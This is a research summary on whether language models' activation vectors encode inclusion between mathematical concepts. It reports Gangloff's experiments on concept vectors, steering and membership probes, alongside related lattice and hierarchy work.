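*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) treats a concept as a set of attributes, such as "can fly", each with its own direction and threshold. The concept is the region where all of its attributes exceed their thresholds. If birds fly, and birds of prey fly and hunt, the region for birds of prey lies inside the region for birds.

Real attributes don't separate this cleanly, so Xiong uses a graded score. Let π_A(m) be the average projection of concept A on the direction for attribute m. Then

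inclusion of A in B = Σ w_B(m) · σ(π_A(m)) / Σ w_B(m)

where σ turns a projection into a number between 0 and 1, and the weight w_B(m) = log(1 + exp(π_B(m))) is larger for attributes that B has strongly. The score is high if A has the attributes that matter for B. Exchanging A and B changes it, so unlike a cosine, it can express the direction of inclusion.

Xiong tested this on WordNet concepts, using attributes that GPT-4o proposed and labelled. For animals in LLaMA3.1-8B, the attribute directions recovered the labels with an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of 82.5, compared with 63.7 for a method based on averages and 45.3 for random directions. The inclusion score recovered WordNet's hierarchy with an F1 of 77.1, compared with 66.7 and 47.3 for the same two baselines. Results were weaker for events and types of cognition.

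These scores are the real evidence. A lattice is an ordering in which any two concepts have a closest common generalisation and a closest common refinement. Any table of objects and attributes produces one, even a random table, so the existence of a lattice isn't evidence. Xiong's own examples also show a limit of the method. The common generalisation of dog and wolf reasonably includes "predator" and "canine", but the common refinement of horse and zebra includes "pony" and "stallion", even though a pony isn't a zebra. The method finds words close to both concepts rather than things that belong to both.

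### A bank of mathematical concepts

Mathematical definitions determine exactly which concepts include others, whereas WordNet's hierarchy is in places a matter of convention. Gangloff assembled 201 mathematical concepts: 101 structures such as groups and metric spaces, 35 techniques such as induction, 24 constructions such as the quotient ring, 18 specific objects such as the integers, 14 properties and operations, and 9 theorems. An inclusion graph has an arrow from one structure to another if every instance of the first is an instance of the second, except where the arrow would follow from others. A structure can have several parents; for example, a field is both an integral domain and a division ring.

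Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts on each concept. It was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. Gangloff took centred vectors from the last token of each text in four models: DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-7B, R1-Qwen-32B and R1-Llama-8B, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The vectors distinguished texts about their concept from other texts with an average AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 across most layers, while word statistics reached 0.98. Even among texts that word statistics scored about equally, the vectors reached only 0.59 to 0.64. Much of the gap between the vectors and word statistics comes from using the last token. Averaging over all tokens raised the vectors' AUROC to between 0.95 and 0.97, but the same average over the model's input vectors, before any layer has processed them, gave 0.90 to 0.91.

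The result was similar for the models' own reasoning. Gangloff had two of the models solve 280 mathematics problems and used the vectors to detect which techniques appeared in their solutions. The AUROC was 0.74 to 0.80, and 0.67 to 0.75 for techniques not named in the solution. Word statistics did about as well, because a proof by induction without the word "induction" still contains phrases such as "base case".

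### Distance without direction

To test inclusion, Gangloff measured how strongly texts about one structure score on the vector of another:

r(c → c′) = average score of texts about c on the vector for c′ / average score of texts about c′ on that vector

The ratio is 1 if texts about c score as high as texts about c′, and 0 if they score like an average text. It was 0.72 to 0.85 when c′ was the parent of c and 0.52 to 0.59 when c′ was an ancestor two steps away, so the vectors reflect how close two structures are in the graph.

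But close structures could score highly on each other without the vectors reflecting inclusion. Gangloff therefore compared pairs in which one structure includes the other with unrelated pairs at the same distance. If the vectors reflected inclusion, the first kind should have higher ratios. A second test asked whether r is higher from the narrower structure to the broader one than in the opposite direction. Both used 97 structures and 520 pairs, and 0.5 is chance:

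| Measure | Four models | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion, at equal distance | 0.49–0.55 | 0.50 |
| Direction of inclusion | 0.54–0.59 | 0.47 |

None of the results differed clearly from chance, but the uncertainty is considerable. For R1-Qwen-7B, the 95% intervals ran from 0.43 to 0.66 for inclusion and from 0.47 to 0.65 for its direction, so a moderate effect remains possible. In that model, the average ratios were somewhat higher for inclusion pairs (0.34) than for unrelated pairs at distance four (0.22). Vectors from Wikipedia articles gave similar results, though for only 95 pairs.

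The perpendicular geometry that Park and colleagues describe was also absent. With their method of computing vectors, the cosine that should be zero was −0.67 to −0.68 for a structure and its parent, and −0.70 for unrelated concepts. One likely reason is that the vector for "animal" came from a list that included all the mammal words, whereas the texts about rings were not made up of texts about fields and other special kinds of ring. Without that overlap, the vectors for a structure and its parent were nearly perpendicular, like those for unrelated concepts.

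### Why a dot product hides inclusion

A short derivation shows that the test of direction had little to work with. For centred vectors, the average score of the texts about c on the vector for c′ is proportional to the dot product of the two vectors. Apart from a correction described below, the ratios are therefore

r(c → c′) = v(c)·v(c′) / |v(c′)|²

r(c′ → c) = v(c)·v(c′) / |v(c)|²

The two ratios have the same numerator, because a dot product is the same in either order. If the dot product is positive, the first ratio divided by the second is |v(c)|² / |v(c′)|², so the first ratio is larger exactly when v(c) is longer than v(c′).

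Suppose the vector for field is (2, 2) and the vector for ring is (2, 0). The ratio is 1 from field to ring and 0.5 from ring to field, which is the right direction. If the ring vector were (4, 0) instead, the ratios would be 0.5 and 1, and the direction would appear reversed. The angle between the vectors is 45 degrees in both cases.

Gangloff scores each text on a vector computed without that text, so the denominator differs slightly from the squared length. This removes the effect of sampling noise, but the denominator still depends on only one of the two concepts, so the test of direction compares one number per concept. If the narrower concept's vector were always the broader concept's vector plus a perpendicular part, as in the animal example, it would always be the longer of the two. But length also depends on how much a concept's texts differ from the average text, which need not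 be related to how general the concept is. Comparing lengths also ranks all concepts in a single order, so the test would label either "ring" or "tree" as broader, even though neither includes the other.

A matrix avoids this symmetry, since a·(Wb) and b·(Wa) can differ. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, estimated a linear map from the activation of a narrower concept, such as Tokyo, to the activation of the broader one, Japan. They used the map to derive a vector for each broader concept in the earlier layer, then tested the vectors on parts of the hierarchy not used to fit the map. In Llama 3.1 8B, these vectors identified the right broader concept 75% of the time, compared with 40% for the plain average of the narrower concepts' activations. Steering with the vectors changed the model's answer to a chosen new broader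 concept in 56% of cases, while steering with the averages did so in 16%.

This is good evidence that a model's activations contain more about inclusion than plain averages show. But Sakata and colleagues fitted a separate map for each subject area and level of the hierarchy, always from the narrower concept to the broader one. The maps can therefore find the parent of a given concept, but they don't determine which of two concepts is broader. Finding the parent also doesn't guarantee control over the output. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the vectors found the right parent 80% of the time, but steering succeeded only 12% of the time.

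### Do the vectors combine like definitions?

Mathematical definitions build on each other. A monoid is a semigroup with an identity element, and a group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse. Gangloff tested whether the vectors combine in a similar way. For 14 structures, the best weighted sum of the vectors for a definition's parts explained about 20% of the structure's vector, compared with 12% to 17% for the same number of random concepts.

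If "having inverses" had a constant direction, the step from monoid to group would be parallel to the step from ring to division ring. Across 21 pairs, steps that added the same requirement had an average cosine of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.005 to 0.014 for different requirements. Noise probably lowers these values, because subtracting the vectors of two similar structures removes much of what they share but none of their sampling errors. But noise is unlikely to fully explain the low cosines, since word statistics from the same texts reached 0.17.

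### Steering in a narrow window

Gangloff steered R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B by adding the vector of a broader structure while they generated text about a narrower one. Gangloff then ran each text back through the model without steering to measure its score on the added concept. In the 32B model, the score rose and fell with the steering only at strengths from 0.15 to 0.55. The range was narrower in the 7B model, from 0.36 to 0.55 for adding the vector and 0.24 to 0.55 for subtracting it. At higher strengths, the text became incoherent. Emotion vectors changed Claude's behaviour at a strength of 0.05, though the model and task were different.

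Even within the window, steering barely changed the text. On prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", steering at a strength of 0.55 raised the concept's score by 0.21 standard deviations, but a language model used as a judge detected almost no increase in content about the concept. Gangloff also edited unsteered texts by inserting one sentence that was about the concept but didn't name it. This raised the score by only 0.15 standard deviations, yet the judge chose the edited text as more about the concept 33 percentage points more often than it chose the original. Steering with a vector can therefore change how the model later reads a text without adding content about the concept that the judge can detect.

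The vectors had more effect where the concept was already relevant. In texts about a narrower structure, the broader structure's name appeared 0.51 times per 100 words. Adding the broader structure's vector raised this frequency to as much as 0.73, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.33.

### Reading and writing vectors

The cosine between a concept vector and the vocabulary direction for the concept's name helps explain the weak steering. Gangloff compared the mathematical vectors with vectors for 48 emotions, computed in the same way. To test their effect on the output, Gangloff added each vector while the model processed fixed texts, then ranked all tokens by how much more likely they became:

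| Concepts | Average cosine with the name's direction (7B, 32B) | Median rank of the name, 7B | Median rank of the name, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.06, 0.09 | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematical, name is a common word | 0.03, 0.02 | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Other mathematical | 0.02, 0.01 | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Gangloff describes the mathematical vectors as nearly perpendicular to their writing vectors, unlike those of emotions. The difference is one of degree, since even a cosine of 0.09 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. It still matters for steering, because the push towards the name is proportional to the cosine. With a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02, a mathematical vector needs 50 to 100 times the strength of its writing vector to push equally hard, compared with 11 to 18 times for an emotion vector.

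Using only the first token of longer names might have exaggerated the gap, but the gap persisted for one-token names. When matching each concept vector to one of 12 names, the 32B model's vectors picked out the right name for 78% of emotions and 28% of mathematical concepts, where chance is 8%. Gangloff's suggested explanation, which remains untested, is that an emotion affects the tone of almost any next word, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connective such as "therefore", which fits any concept.

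### What the model knows about membership

The model might not represent which of two concepts includes the other, or the vectors might fail to capture it. To find out which, Gangloff examined a related question, whether a particular object is an instance of a structure. The hardest cases are near misses. For example, S₃ (the permutations of three items) is a group but not an abelian one, because the order of its operations matters.

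Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones, such as "S₃ is an abelian group". The probe was tested on each structure after training only on statements about other structures, so it couldn't have memorised which objects belong to the one being tested. It still separated true statements from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 in R1-Qwen-7B and 0.98 in R1-Qwen-32B. A probe on word counts did worse than chance, at 0.20. So the models represent membership in a linearly readable form. But the probe uses one direction for truth across all structures, so its success doesn't show that "abelian group" has a vector that marks its members.

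The ordinary concept vectors mostly failed this test, with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.67. They scored "ℤ is not a field" about the same as "ℤ is a field" (ℤ is the integers). Texts about S₃ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers, which do form an abelian group. Gangloff attributes this to S₃ being the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about it discuss commutativity. The vectors measure what a text is about rather than what is true of the object. For emotions the two usually coincide, because a text about anger is usually an angry text.

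Another difference-in-means vector did much better. Gangloff used questions of the form "Is x a c?" and took the activation at the last token of the object's name, before the structure appears in the question. The new vector is the average activation for objects that belong to the structure minus the average for those that don't. On objects left out of the calculation, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.89 for the questions and 0.73 to 0.89 for longer texts about the objects. Part of the concept vectors' failure therefore comes from the texts, token position and baseline used to compute them, rather than from averaging itself. The new method also avoids the symmetry of the dot product, because it compares an object's activation with a structure's vector instead of comparing two concept vectors of the same kind.

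Gangloff also tried six closely matched contrasts, such as the integers and S₃ for "abelian group". On the longer texts, the new vector got at most two of the six right. It may therefore separate broad types of object, such as number systems and permutation groups, better than it separates objects that meet the exact definition from those that don't. The experiment also tested how objects relate to structures, so it doesn't establish that a similar vector would recover inclusion between two structures.

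Several of the negative results come from small samples, including the 14 definitions, the 21 added requirements and 12 pairs of structures for steering. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the texts were generated. The successful vector was computed with different texts, a different token position and a different baseline from the unsuccessful ones, so it is unclear which change mattered. Gangloff proposes computing vectors for every combination of the three, for several kinds of concept, to separate their effects.
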